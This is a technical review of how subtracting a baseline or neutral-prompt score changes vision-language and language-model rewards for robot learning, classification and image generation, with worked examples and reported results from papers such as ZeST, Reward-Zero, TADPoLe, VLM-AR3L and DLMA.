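Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, proposed a framework called ZeST. The user specifies a change, for example with one picture of a closed microwave and one of an open microwave. The program then compares this change with the change in the robot's own camera image since the start. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, whose method is called LAMP, use a version with two texts:

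R(state) = (s − s₀)·(g − u)

Here s₀ is the embedding of the first image, g comes from an instruction such as "open microwave", and u comes from the inverse instruction, "close microwave". Multiplying out gives

R(state) = s·(g − u) − s₀·(g − u)

The second term is a constant offset that the agent cannot influence, because the first image and both texts are fixed once the episode begins. When episodes have a fixed length, this offset does not change the order of policies. The first term is the score difference for a contrastive prompt pair, so any change in the agent's preferences comes from the inverse instruction. Without that instruction, the reward would be (s − s₀)·g, which ranks the frames of an episode exactly as plain similarity does.

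Subtracting the starting value may still make learning easier. LAMP changes the objects and the wall and table textures from episode to episode, so the score difference starts at a different level each time. With the subtraction, every episode starts at zero, which could help an algorithm that has to predict returns across many scenes.

The inverse instruction can also be a poor contrast. The natural inverse of "pick up the cup" is "put down the cup", but a single frame of a gripper holding a cup just above the table fits both.

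Cui and colleagues did not use the dot product. They tried cosine similarity and L2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance) between the two changes, and with either of these the first image does affect the ranking. The cosine divides by the size of the visual change, so a slight movement in the right direction can score as high as a finished task. For the distance, assume that all the embeddings have length 1. The squared distance is then

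‖(s − s₀) − (g − u)‖² = (2 − 2 s·s₀) + ‖g − u‖² − 2(s − s₀)·(g − u)

A smaller distance means a better match, so this version ranks frames by s·(g − u) + s·s₀. The s·s₀ term raises the score of frames that look like the first one, so the ranking favours reaching the goal with as little visible change as possible.

For goals given as text, the distance version with differences did best in the paper's first comparison, on recorded episodes from a simulated kitchen. The comparison used total variation, which measures how far the frames' shares of the total score are from the ideal, where only frames that meet the goal have any weight. Subtracting a constant from every score can improve this measure without changing the ranking. If two frames score 0.30 and 0.28, their shares are 0.52 and 0.48. After subtracting 0.27 from both, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Some of the advantage over raw embeddings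 may have come from this effect.

Cui and colleagues also report that ZeST was 14 times as good as random guessing at picking out frames that met the goal, and that policies trained on recorded data using its scores did better than policies that copied the data. These headline results cover a framework that accepts photographs and sketches as well as text, so they provide little evidence about text differences in particular.

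### ZeST against R3M

LAMP uses model rewards only for pretraining. The agent first practises on many instructions in scenes full of random objects, and then learns one task from a scripted reward. The default pretraining reward comes from R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people. R3M's scoring network takes the first image, the current image and the instruction, and learned to give higher scores as a video progresses. It can use the first image to judge what has changed, instead of subtracting a baseline score.

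Adeniji and colleagues compared pretraining with R3M and with ZeST, which used CLIP, on the Pick Up Cup task. They found R3M consistently good and ZeST reasonably good, and concluded that LAMP does not depend on a particular model.

This is a weak test of the double difference. The language reward had a weight of only 0.1 during pretraining, with the other 0.9 going to a bonus for novelty, and the scripted reward then had a chance to correct whatever the agent had learned. Another experiment suggests how forgiving the set-up is. When Adeniji and colleagues switched off the novelty bonus, pretraining on snippets of Shakespeare worked about as well as pretraining on relevant instructions. (With the bonus, Shakespeare did much worse.)

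Adeniji and colleagues also plotted the scores of R3M, ZeST and a third model over an expert's episode. All three sets of scores were very noisy and did not rise smoothly, although R3M's followed the expert's progress best. They took this as a reason not to train directly on such scores.

### Reward-Zero: a penalty for looking like the start

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, put the current state into both terms. Their method gives each frame a value, which they call its potential:

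potential = 0.7 s·g − 0.3 s·s₀

The second term penalizes similarity to the first image. The penalty is largest at the start, when s·s₀ is 1, and any visible change reduces it. Lowering s·s₀ by 0.07 raises the potential as much as raising s·g by 0.03.

This can reward changes unrelated to the goal. In the following invented example, the goal is "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

| Frame | s·g | s·s₀ | Potential |
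|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.24 | 1.00 | −0.132 |
| Drawer open | 0.26 | 0.95 | −0.103 |
| Arm blocking the camera | 0.22 | 0.80 | −0.086 |

Plain similarity would rank the open drawer first and the blocked camera last. With the penalty, the blocked camera has the highest potential because it looks least like the starting scene. Using a neutral text such as "a robot arm beside a cabinet" as the baseline would probably reward the blocked camera less, since the baseline score would not depend on similarity to one particular image.

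Zhang and colleagues expect the penalty to reward forward steps more than backward ones. They consider this acceptable because "episodes always progress forward from the initial state". That is true of recordings of successful robots, but an agent that is still learning also drops things, knocks them over and moves away from the goal. All of these actions make the scene look different from the starting scene.

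### Eighteen steps forward

The test of the potential used six recorded episodes from five simulated tasks. Each episode supplied four frames, taken when the task was 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% complete. That gives three steps between consecutive frames per episode, or 18 in all. A method passed a step if its reward for that step was above 0.001.

The alternatives to CLIP were captioning pipelines, in which a generative VLM with 3 billion parameters describes the frame and a text encoder compares the description with the goal. Zhang and colleagues tried three prompts for the captions. The table also gives the number of episodes in which a direct jump from 0% to 100% earned a clearly positive reward and the number in which the potential rose at every step.

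| Method | Steps passed (of 18) | Jumps passed (of 6) | Episodes always rising (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with the penalty | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Captions, goal shown | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Captions, goal hidden | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Captions, completed actions only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CLIP leads the best captions by only one step, and a coin toss would pass at least 13 of 18 steps about 5% of the time. But CLIP is clearly faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per frame compared with about 2 seconds for a caption.

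The test also favors the penalty. The first step of each episode and the full jump both begin at the starting frame, where s·s₀ is at its maximum, so the penalty always falls in both comparisons. CLIP can fail them only if the goal score drops enough to cancel that gain, or if the frames look almost the same. If CLIP passed all six first steps, it passed 7 of the other 12. All the frames come from successful episodes, so a reward for any visible change could also do well.

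Zhang and colleagues call the penalty "practically beneficial", but their comparison includes neither a CLIP score without it nor a score based on the penalty alone. Both would have taken little computation on the same 24 frames. Without them, we cannot tell how many of CLIP's 13 steps are due to the goal text, how many are due to the penalty, and whether the penalty turned any correct steps into errors.

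### Captions that repeat the goal

In the captioning pipelines, when the prompt included the goal, the VLM tended to repeat its wording even if nothing had happened yet. It described a peg as "partially inserted" when the peg was lying on the table. The text encoder's output for the caption was then similar to its output for the goal, so the starting frame got a high score. Goals phrased as commands, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", made this worse, so Zhang and colleagues phrased them as end states instead.

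Hiding the goal from the VLM removed the echo, but the caption might then leave out the detail that mattered. The number of steps passed stayed at 12.

To stop the VLM from overstating progress, the third prompt asked it to list only actions it could see had been completed, and to write "No actions completed" if it was unsure. The VLM wrote this for every frame. Identical captions have identical scores, so every step earned zero reward and the pipeline passed none of the 18.

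### What CLIP could see

CLIP's potential tracked progress well when the change was large, as when a drawer opened or a four-legged robot walked to a target. It was noisier for stacking cubes and inserting a peg. At CLIP's resolution, the peg was about 7 pixels long and fitted inside one of the 32-pixel squares that the model divides an image into. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the signal improves with visual salience, or how much the change stands out. The penalty may add to this dependence, since a conspicuous change lowers s·s₀ more than a subtle one.

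They then added Reward-Zero to a hand-written reward and trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm. On the walking task, these agents learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained with the hand-written reward alone. But the robot has to leave its starting position to succeed, and a reward for looking different from the start could help with that even if CLIP ignored the text, so the training runs do not separate the two terms either.

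It is also unclear how much of the full reward was active. Reward-Zero includes a bonus that switches on gradually as the potential approaches a threshold, 0.7 by default. Typical CLIP similarities give potentials near −0.1, as in the example above, so with the default steepness the bonus would be less than a thousandth of its full size. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the weight of the bonus affected learning, so they may have rescaled the potential or used a different threshold in training.

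### Predicting the picture with and without the prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models offer another kind of baseline. They generate an image by removing noise, which they learn to do by predicting the random noise added to training images. A model can make this prediction with or without a text prompt. The prediction without a prompt reflects what the model has learned about images in general, so it can serve as the baseline.

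Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, built a reward called TADPoLe on this comparison. After each action, the program does the following:

1. It renders the new frame and adds random noise n to it.
2. The diffusion model predicts the noise twice, once with the goal prompt (n₁) and once with no prompt (n₀).
3. The program calculates two numbers from the predictions:

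alignment = ‖n₁ − n₀‖²

reconstruction = ‖n₀ − n‖² − ‖n₁ − n‖²

4. It multiplies each by a weight, compresses it with a logarithm that keeps the sign, and adds the two.

The alignment term measures how much the prompt changes the prediction. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that if the noisy frame contains traces of what the prompt describes, the model will pull the image toward that content, whereas an unrelated prompt will have little effect. This depends on adding the right amount of noise. In their experiments, the alignment term was crucial to the method's success.

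The reconstruction term measures whether the prompt makes the prediction more accurate. It is closely related to the score difference. A diffusion model's prediction error, averaged suitably over noise levels, gives an approximate upper bound on −log p of the image. Subtracting the error with the prompt from the error without it therefore gives a rough estimate of

log p(image | prompt) − log p(image)

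This leaves only the fit between image and text. The estimate is noisy because each reward uses only one noise level and one noise sample.

The alignment term can be positive when the reconstruction term is negative. In a one-dimensional example, the true noise is 0 and the prediction without a prompt is 0.2. If the prompt moves the prediction to 0.1, alignment is 0.01 and reconstruction is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If the prompt moves it to 0.3, alignment is still 0.01, but reconstruction is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A prompt that fits the frame and one that moves the prediction equally far in the wrong direction therefore get the same alignment score.

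The formula also partly works against its purpose. Luo and colleagues want the agent to move naturally, and they treat accurate reconstruction as a sign that a frame looks natural. But the reconstruction term subtracts the error without the prompt, so a natural-looking frame adds no reward through this term unless the prompt improves the prediction. The subtraction removes much of the general preference for natural images that they hoped to pass on to the agent, which is an advantage for someone trying to remove the typicality preference.

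TADPoLe used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to train a simulated humanoid and dog for 2 million steps in scenes with green grass and a blue sky. The agents learned poses and ways of moving from text alone, and people who compared the results judged them more natural. On robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, where the agent also received a reward for success, Luo and colleagues describe the method as competitive. A second version replaces the image model with a video model, since a single frame cannot show speed. These results support the method as a whole, but they do not show how much the comparison with an unprompted prediction helps avoid typical but wrong outcomes.

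### Asking which of two frames is closer

Subtracting one frame's score from another's works only if the model ranks the two frames correctly. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) tested this on 10,000 pairs of frames from each of three Meta-World tasks. They used SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP. Before any training on robot data, SigLIP2 gave the better frame the higher similarity only 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. After they trained it on successful demonstrations from other tasks to score later frames above earlier ones, the figure rose to 68.9%.

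A generative VLM can take both frames at once and answer a question about them. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show the model the current frame, an earlier frame and the task, and ask which frame is closer to the goal. The reward is +1 if the model chooses the current frame, −1 if it chooses the earlier one, and 0 if it gives no valid answer. The prompt can also include the starting scene as a third image, which serves as a reference and is not subtracted.

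They trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM for this on videos from 24 datasets, using frame order as the label. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering, rose from 0.257 to 0.296. If every answer was valid and the pairs were balanced, these values correspond to about 63% and 65% correct. On simulated episodes from the later experiments, the trained model got the direction of change right about 85% of the time.

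Wu and colleagues then used the rewards to improve a robot policy that had already learned from demonstrations. They also trained a second model to score progress from 0 to 1 and a third to judge whether the task was complete. These are the success rates in the simulator ManiSkill3:

| Reward for further training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Frame comparison, VLM without special training | 53.3 |
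| Frame comparison, trained VLM | 56.6 |
| Task completion, trained VLM | 57.0 |
| Progress score, trained VLM | 58.9 |
| Sum of all three trained rewards | 55.3 |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7 |

Frame comparison gained one percentage point, less than the 3.3-point spread between evaluation seeds for the original policy. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The simulator's own reward gained only 5 points, so this test is unlikely to show large differences between rewards.

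Comparing frames was also slow. A query took about 7 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for a progress score, mostly because the model wrote a short explanation first. To save time, the program queried the model once every 10 steps and repeated the reward in between. When it queried every 16 steps, the success rate with frame comparison fell to 52.6%, perhaps because the repeated reward was out of date. On real robots, Wu and colleagues improved performance on all four tasks they tried, but they used the progress score there.

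### Learning from comparisons instead of asking every time

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs about a twentieth as many VLM queries as querying during every episode, because it asks a VLM to compare only a sample of frame pairs and trains small networks on the answers. One network gives each frame an absolute reward. A second compares the current frame with the frame 16 steps earlier, in both orders, and gives a relative reward of +1, −1 or 0. The relative reward is 0 unless the two results agree. The final reward is the average of the two rewards. This method also produced better agents than querying during every episode, probably because training smooths out some of the VLM's errors.

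Chen and colleagues checked Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels on 100 pairs of images for each of ten tasks. Half the pairs showed an improvement. The model labeled 70% to 91% of pairs correctly, depending on the task, when given the best prompt for each one. With the simpler prompt they used for training, its accuracy was 58% on a task that involved moving a glass of water.

CLIP chose correctly between 7% and 67% of the time. The 7% result is more interesting than one near 50%, because reversing CLIP's choices would have made nearly all of them correct. The goal text was "The drawer is opened.", and CLIP apparently gave higher scores to frames in which the drawer was less open. Because the drawer starts closed, a penalty on similarity to the first image would favor frames in which it is more open.

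On six of the ten tasks, VLM-AR3L's agents succeeded every time, and so did those of RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns only an absolute reward from a VLM's comparisons. The other four tasks were in Minecraft:

| Task | CLIP similarity | Absolute reward only (RL-VLM-F) | Absolute and relative (VLM-AR3L) | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
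| Milk a cow | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

VLM-AR3L beat both other model-based rewards on all four tasks. The figures come from the best checkpoint, with three seeds and five episodes per seed, and the standard errors for RL-VLM-F are between 0.22 and 0.38. VLM-AR3L's consistent lead across the tasks is more convincing than the size of its lead on any one of them.

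The relative reward works best when no state is the final goal. In a small test called RingWorld, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop. An absolute reward fails because it encourages the agent to stop at whichever state has the highest reward, while a relative reward can favour clockwise movement from every state.

The same property could cause trouble in tasks that have an end. A comparison reflects the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to open a drawer slowly, lets it snap shut, and starts again. In each cycle, the relative reward would be −1 for about 16 steps after the drawer shuts and +1 for the other 84, averaging 0.68 per step. An agent that opens the drawer and waits gets 0 once nothing is moving. Adding the absolute reward can prevent this. If it rises evenly from −1 to 1 as the drawer opens, the combined reward averages 0.34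 per step for the cycle and 0.5 for waiting with the drawer open. Chen and colleagues did not test for this behaviour, but they found that the combination consistently outperformed either reward alone.

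## Subtracting a neutral prompt from language-model scores

TADPoLe compares what a diffusion model predicts with and without a goal prompt. The same comparison is simpler with a language model, which gives the probability of a text directly. The program scores a text x twice, once after a prompt c that describes the task and once after a neutral prompt c₀ that leaves the task out, and subtracts:

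score(x) = log p(x | c) − λ log p(x | c₀)

The score is the raw log-probability at λ = 0 and the log-probability difference at λ = 1, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the text is under the task prompt than under the neutral prompt. If p(x | c₀) equals the text's general probability p(x), this difference is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures only the fit between text and task.

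The subtraction's effect on an agent depends on which text the program scores. If x is a proposed action, a plan or a caption of the current state, x changes with the agent's behaviour, and so does the neutral score. If x is a fixed goal, such as "The drawer is open", and c describes the state, the neutral score stays the same throughout the task.

### A common action and a rare one

In this invented example, the task prompt is "A pan of oil is on fire. The cook should" and the neutral prompt is "The cook should". Water makes an oil fire spread, so covering the pan with a lid is the right choice.

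| Action | Probability after task prompt | Probability after neutral prompt | Ratio | Log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pour water on it" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 3.00 |
| "slide a lid over it" | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 80 | 4.38 |

The raw score favours water by a factor of 2.5. But cooks often pour water on things, so the water phrase is already ten times as likely as the lid phrase under the neutral prompt. Mentioning the fire multiplies the probability of the lid phrase by 80 and that of the water phrase by only 20, so the lid scores higher once the neutral score is subtracted.

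Partial subtraction would also work. The raw scores differ by log 2.5 = 0.92 and the neutral scores by log 10 = 2.30, so the lid scores higher when λ exceeds 0.92/2.30 = 0.40.

This depends on the model associating burning oil with lids. If mentioning the fire had raised both probabilities by a factor of 20, the two differences would be equal, and the lid would not score higher for any λ up to 1.

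### Multiple-choice answers

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains how a model can favour a wrong answer even when it gives high probability to another wording of the right one. One question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not an option. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", a rarer name for nearly the same thing, so a common but wrong word can score higher.

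Their neutral prompt is a fragment of the task's format, such as "because" for "The bar closed because". They also considered the probability of the answer with nothing before it, but these estimates varied wildly, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn to score isolated excerpts.

They compared several scoring rules on 16 sets of questions, giving the models no worked examples. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3, in per cent:

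| Test | Raw log-probability | Average per token | Log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Averaging the score per token is a common way to keep long answers from ranking lower just because they are long. Subtracting the neutral score removes much of the same length penalty, because extra words lower that score too.

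The difference was the best rule, or tied for best, on about two thirds of the tests at this size. It may have lost on HellaSwag and ARC Easy because subtraction removes an answer's general probability, which is useful evidence in both. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many of them are strange even out of context, so their general probability helps to identify them. Many of the answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which seems to favour likely wording. An agent choosing from a list that includes garbled or impossible actions would presumably have the same problem with subtraction.

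An agent may also write its own actions instead of picking them from a list. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) adapts the subtraction to model-generated text, for a system that tracks what a user has asked for.

### Calibrating with an empty input

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used the same idea to classify texts with GPT-3. The prompt contained a few labelled examples followed by the text to classify, and the model's answer was the label name with the highest probability. To get a baseline, they replaced that text with a string with no content, such as "N/A".

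With one prompt, which contained a negative and a positive film review, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. Zhao and colleagues divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and choose the label with the largest result. Subtracting the log-probabilities would rank the labels the same way. A review that GPT-3 rates 60% positive would get 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer would change to "Negative".

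The neutral prompt keeps the same examples in the same order, because the bias depends on both. With a smaller GPT-3, reversing the order of two examples reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. A neutral prompt without the examples would not capture this part of the bias.

Another part comes from the label names. On a set of texts divided evenly among 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict label names more often when they were more common on the web (r = 0.67).

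Without examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest model's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% on this set and from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews, a set of news stories. Calibration had little effect when the model already did well. With eight examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy on film reviews was 95.6% before calibration and 95.3% after.

The 30-point gain on AGNews seems to have made up for a prompt that suited the model badly, and better wording might have achieved much of it. Holtzman and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 on the same dataset with their own prompt, also without examples, and it scored 75.4% with no correction and 74.7% with the log-probability difference. On film reviews, they averaged over 15 prompts. Subtraction raised the largest model's mean from 72.5% to 74.8%, while the standard deviation between prompts was about 15 points.

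The neutral input also affects the result. These are some of the accuracies that Zhao and colleagues measured:

| Neutral input | Film reviews (%) | News topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Average of three inputs | 79.0 | 66.5 |

Every input tested was better than none, but "abc" did well on one task and worst on the other. The average of "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string, shown in the last row, was at or near the top on both tasks. Averaging several neutral prompts is an easy precaution for a designer who cannot check each one.

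### Tuning the subtraction weight

Both of these methods use λ = 1, while *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tunes λ. Most of its experiments use BLIP, a VLM that can write captions. The method scores each candidate caption by its average log-probability per token given the image. For the baseline, it replaces the image with random noise. A few noise images are enough, and on one test three worked slightly better than 1,000 real images from the training data.

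They derive the weight from Bayes' rule. Suppose that what a caption looks like as an image is the same in training and in use, and only the frequency of captions changes. Then

p_use(x | image) ∝ p_train(x | image) · p_use(x) / p_train(x)

If captions are as common in use as they were in training, the last fraction is 1 and the best λ is 0. If every candidate is equally likely to be right before seeing the image, p_use(x) is constant and the best λ is 1. A λ between 0 and 1 is best when p_use(x) is proportional to p_train(x) raised to the power 1 − λ. The best λ therefore depends on the candidates as well as the model. For an agent, it should be lower when the correct actions tend to be ordinary.

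These are the accuracies in per cent for choosing the right caption or label:

| Test | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO-Flickr (scrambled wrong captions) | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| SugarCrepe, "Add" part (fluent wrong captions) | 91.0 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| Winoground | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |
| COCO | 19.7 | 46.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | 18.6 | 36.2 | 40.0 |

In ARO-Flickr, the wrong captions are scrambled sentences such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". BLIP gets 99.1% on this test with noise in place of the image, so subtracting the noise score removes nearly everything needed to solve it. In Winoground, each item has two images and two captions, and a model gets a point only if it picks the right caption for both images, so a fixed preference for one caption earns no point.

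Lin and colleagues say SugarCrepe tends to benefit from the correction, but only subtraction with a tuned weight helped, and full subtraction lowered accuracy on all three parts of the benchmark. BLIP scored 71% to 77% on SugarCrepe when given noise instead of images, while guessing gives 50%, so even these fluent wrong captions differ from the right ones in how likely they are as text.

Full subtraction can fail because rare texts gain too much from it. Suppose the cook could also "douse it with gravy", with a probability of 0.00002 after the task prompt and 0.0000001 after the neutral one. The scores at three weights are then:

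| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pour water on it" | −3.91 | 0.23 | 3.00 |
| "slide a lid over it" | −4.83 | 0.70 | 4.38 |
| "douse it with gravy" | −10.82 | −1.15 | 5.30 |

The gravy scores highest at λ = 1 because people would rarely mention it if there were no fire to put out. The lid scores highest only when λ is between 0.40 and 0.87.

On Winoground, COCO, ImageNet and two similar benchmarks, the tuned values of λ were between 0.67 and 0.99. To find them, Lin and colleagues used labelled data, including half of the Winoground items and one image per class for ImageNet. A designer tuning λ for an agent would need a similar set of actions or captions with known right answers. Setting λ = 1, which requires no labels, was still better than λ = 0 on these five benchmarks, but not on ARO-Flickr or SugarCrepe.

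The theory also predicts that λ should be 0 on the model's own training data. Lin and colleagues tested this on random subsets and found that the best λ was between 0.54 and 0.84. When BLIP chose among 1,000 captions, it was right 37.1% of the time with the raw score and 85.7% with the tuned one. BLIP therefore seems to favour common captions more than their frequency in training justifies. This fits Shwartz and Choi's finding that language models can amplify reporting bias instead of just copying it.

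### Scoring answers with two opposite prompts

The second prompt can also ask for the opposite of what the designer wants. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, used such prompts to train chat models without human ratings, in a method called DLMA. In one of their prompt pairs, one prompt tells the model that it follows strict ethical guidelines, and the other tells it that it can produce any content regardless of ethics.

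1. The model answers each question twice, once after the positive prompt c₊ (answer x₁) and once after the negative prompt c₋ (answer x₂).
2. The program calculates the log-probability difference between the two prompts for each answer, and subtracts the second answer's difference from the first's:

R = [log p(x₁ | c₊) − log p(x₁ | c₋)] − [log p(x₂ | c₊) − log p(x₂ | c₋)]

(The question is also part of every prompt.)

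3. Training makes the model more likely to give x₁ than x₂, compared with the model before training. The larger R is, the larger the gap it aims for, up to a limit.

If a phrase is equally likely after both prompts, its contributions cancel within each bracket, so common phrasing alone adds nothing to the score. As with subtracting an undesired description of an image, the subtraction also rewards an answer for being unlikely after the bad prompt.

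Liu and colleagues checked how often the sign of R matched the preference of GPT-4 or human judges. Guessing would match about 50% of the time. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and compared R with asking the same model directly which answer was better.

| Method and model | Own answers: GPT-4 | Own answers: people | Existing answers: GPT-4 | Existing answers: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, 7B | 77.4% | 79.4% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
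| R, 13B | 81.6% | 80.4% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Asking, 7B | 55.5% | 56.8% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Asking, 13B | 56.5% | 60.6% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The high agreement on the model's own answers may be less impressive than it looks. An answer is, on average, more likely after the prompt that produced it, so R tends to be positive by construction, and most of the scores were above 0. A rule that always preferred the answer from the positive prompt would therefore agree with R on most pairs and might do nearly as well.

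The size of R also seems informative. In one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answer from the positive prompt 35% of the time when R was between 0 and 10, and 80% of the time when it was above 30.

R did little better than guessing on existing answers, where no such advantage applies. This is a concern for agents because their actions often come from a fixed set and their captions may come from another model.

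GPT-4 compared answers to safety questions from models trained with DLMA and with several alternatives. DLMA won 30% of comparisons against a version without the reward score and lost 17%, with the rest tied. It won 53% and lost 24% against a version that wrote both answers after the same prompt. So the opposite prompts seem to have helped more by producing different answers than by scoring them. DLMA also did about as well as reinforcement learning from human ratings, winning 40% of comparisons and losing 38%.

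### When the scored text is one fixed goal

A reward for a single task often scores the same goal text in every state. With g for that text, the corrected reward is

log p(g | state) − λ log p(g | c₀)

The second term does not depend on the state, so for any one goal, subtracting it cannot change the ranking of policies when episodes have a fixed length. The term differs between goals, so if an agent trains on several, subtracting it could make rewards for long and short goal texts easier to compare.

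Holtzman and colleagues showed this by reversing the COPA questions. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", instead of scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". This made the scored text the same for both options. At each of the eight model sizes, raw log-probability, the average per token and the log-probability difference then gave the same accuracy, which was 83.6% for the largest model.

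Lin and colleagues' results are closer to an agent's reward because they include choosing between images for a fixed caption. With a newer VLM, LLaVA-1.5, full subtraction raised the score for choosing captions on Winoground from 36.3 to 44.3. The score for choosing images was 37.0 with and without subtraction.

In theory, the fixed-goal score doesn't need this correction. By Bayes' rule, it ranks states by p(state | g)/p(state), so it already divides by how common each state is. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as reasons for the bar closing, which makes the second about 55 times less likely. When the model instead scored "the bar closed" given each reason, the log-probability was about −12 in both cases.

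Real models do not follow the theory exactly. PMI is symmetric, so subtraction on the original questions should give the same answers as the reversed questions, but the largest GPT-3 scored 89.2% with subtraction on the original questions and 83.6% on the reversed ones. Holtzman and colleagues think the original phrasing was more natural. Raw scoring did better on the reversed questions at only four of the eight model sizes and worse at three, including the largest, although they write that it does better. If c is a caption that echoes the goal's wording, p(g | c) can be high whatever has happened.

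To change an agent's preferences, a baseline has to keep the state and replace the goal, as s·b does for images. TOPReward, which scores the answer "True" given a video and an instruction, could subtract the score of "True" for the same video and a neutral instruction. If the VLM tends to answer "True" for any clear, well-lit video, that tendency would raise both scores, and the subtraction would at least partly remove it.

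### PromptEcho

*PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators with a reward from a frozen VLM. The generator makes an image from a prompt, and the VLM receives the image with the request "Describe this image in detail." The reward is the average log-probability per token that the VLM assigns to the original prompt as the image's description.

The formula has no term for the prompt's prior probability. The training prompts are captions, typically 200 to 400 words long, and the VLM could predict many of those words from the preceding ones without seeing the image. Leaving out the term hardly matters for training, because the generator makes eight images for each prompt and the program subtracts their mean reward from each image's reward. A neutral score for the prompt would lower all eight rewards equally, so subtracting the mean would cancel it.

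PromptEcho improved both generators tested. A Gemini model compared how well images made before and after training followed the prompt. For one generator, Z-Image, the Gemini model preferred the trained version in 61.5% of comparisons and the original in 34.7%.

When the same VLM wrote out a score instead, the trained generator won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 31.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the VLM often giving the same score to every image for a prompt. The log-probability can distinguish between these images even without a neutral prompt.

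Subtracting the mean does not remove a preference for images that are vivid or easy to caption, because these qualities vary among the eight images. To counter this preference, PromptEcho would need to score a second text, such as a generic caption, for each image and subtract that score from the original score.

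## How much of the preference for typical and vivid outcomes is removed

Subtracting a second score removes a preference only to the extent that the second score shares it. The score from a neutral prompt presumably shares some of the preference for typical outcomes. A simple model can illustrate how the result depends on the size of that share. The model does not come from the papers discussed here.

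### A three-part model

Suppose that a state's goal score, apart from a constant, is the sum of three parts:

s·g = m + v + q

- m is the task match, or how far the state does what the goal asks.
- v is general appeal, which raises the score whatever the goal is, for example because the scene is clear, familiar or striking.
- q is closeness to the textbook picture of the goal. For "kneeling", this might be an upright robot seen from the side.

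The baseline score contains k·v, where k measures how strongly the baseline prompt responds to general appeal compared with the goal prompt. Leaving out everything else in the baseline score, subtraction gives

s·g − λ s·b = m + (1 − λk)·v + q

For example, a vivid wrong state might score 0.04 higher than the right state in general appeal and 0.02 lower in task match, with no difference in q. The plain reward is then 0.02 higher for the wrong state. The table shows how much of its lead in appeal remains after subtraction. The right state scores higher when the remaining lead is below 0.02.

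| k | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0400 | 0.0280 | 0.0200 |
| 0.9 | 0.0400 | 0.0184 | 0.0040 |
| 1.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0112 | −0.0080 |

At λ = 0.6, which corresponds to α = 0.5 in goal-baseline regularization, the right state wins narrowly if k is 0.9 and loses if k is 0.5. The break-even point is k = 0.83. So the same subtraction weight can be enough for one baseline prompt and too small for another.

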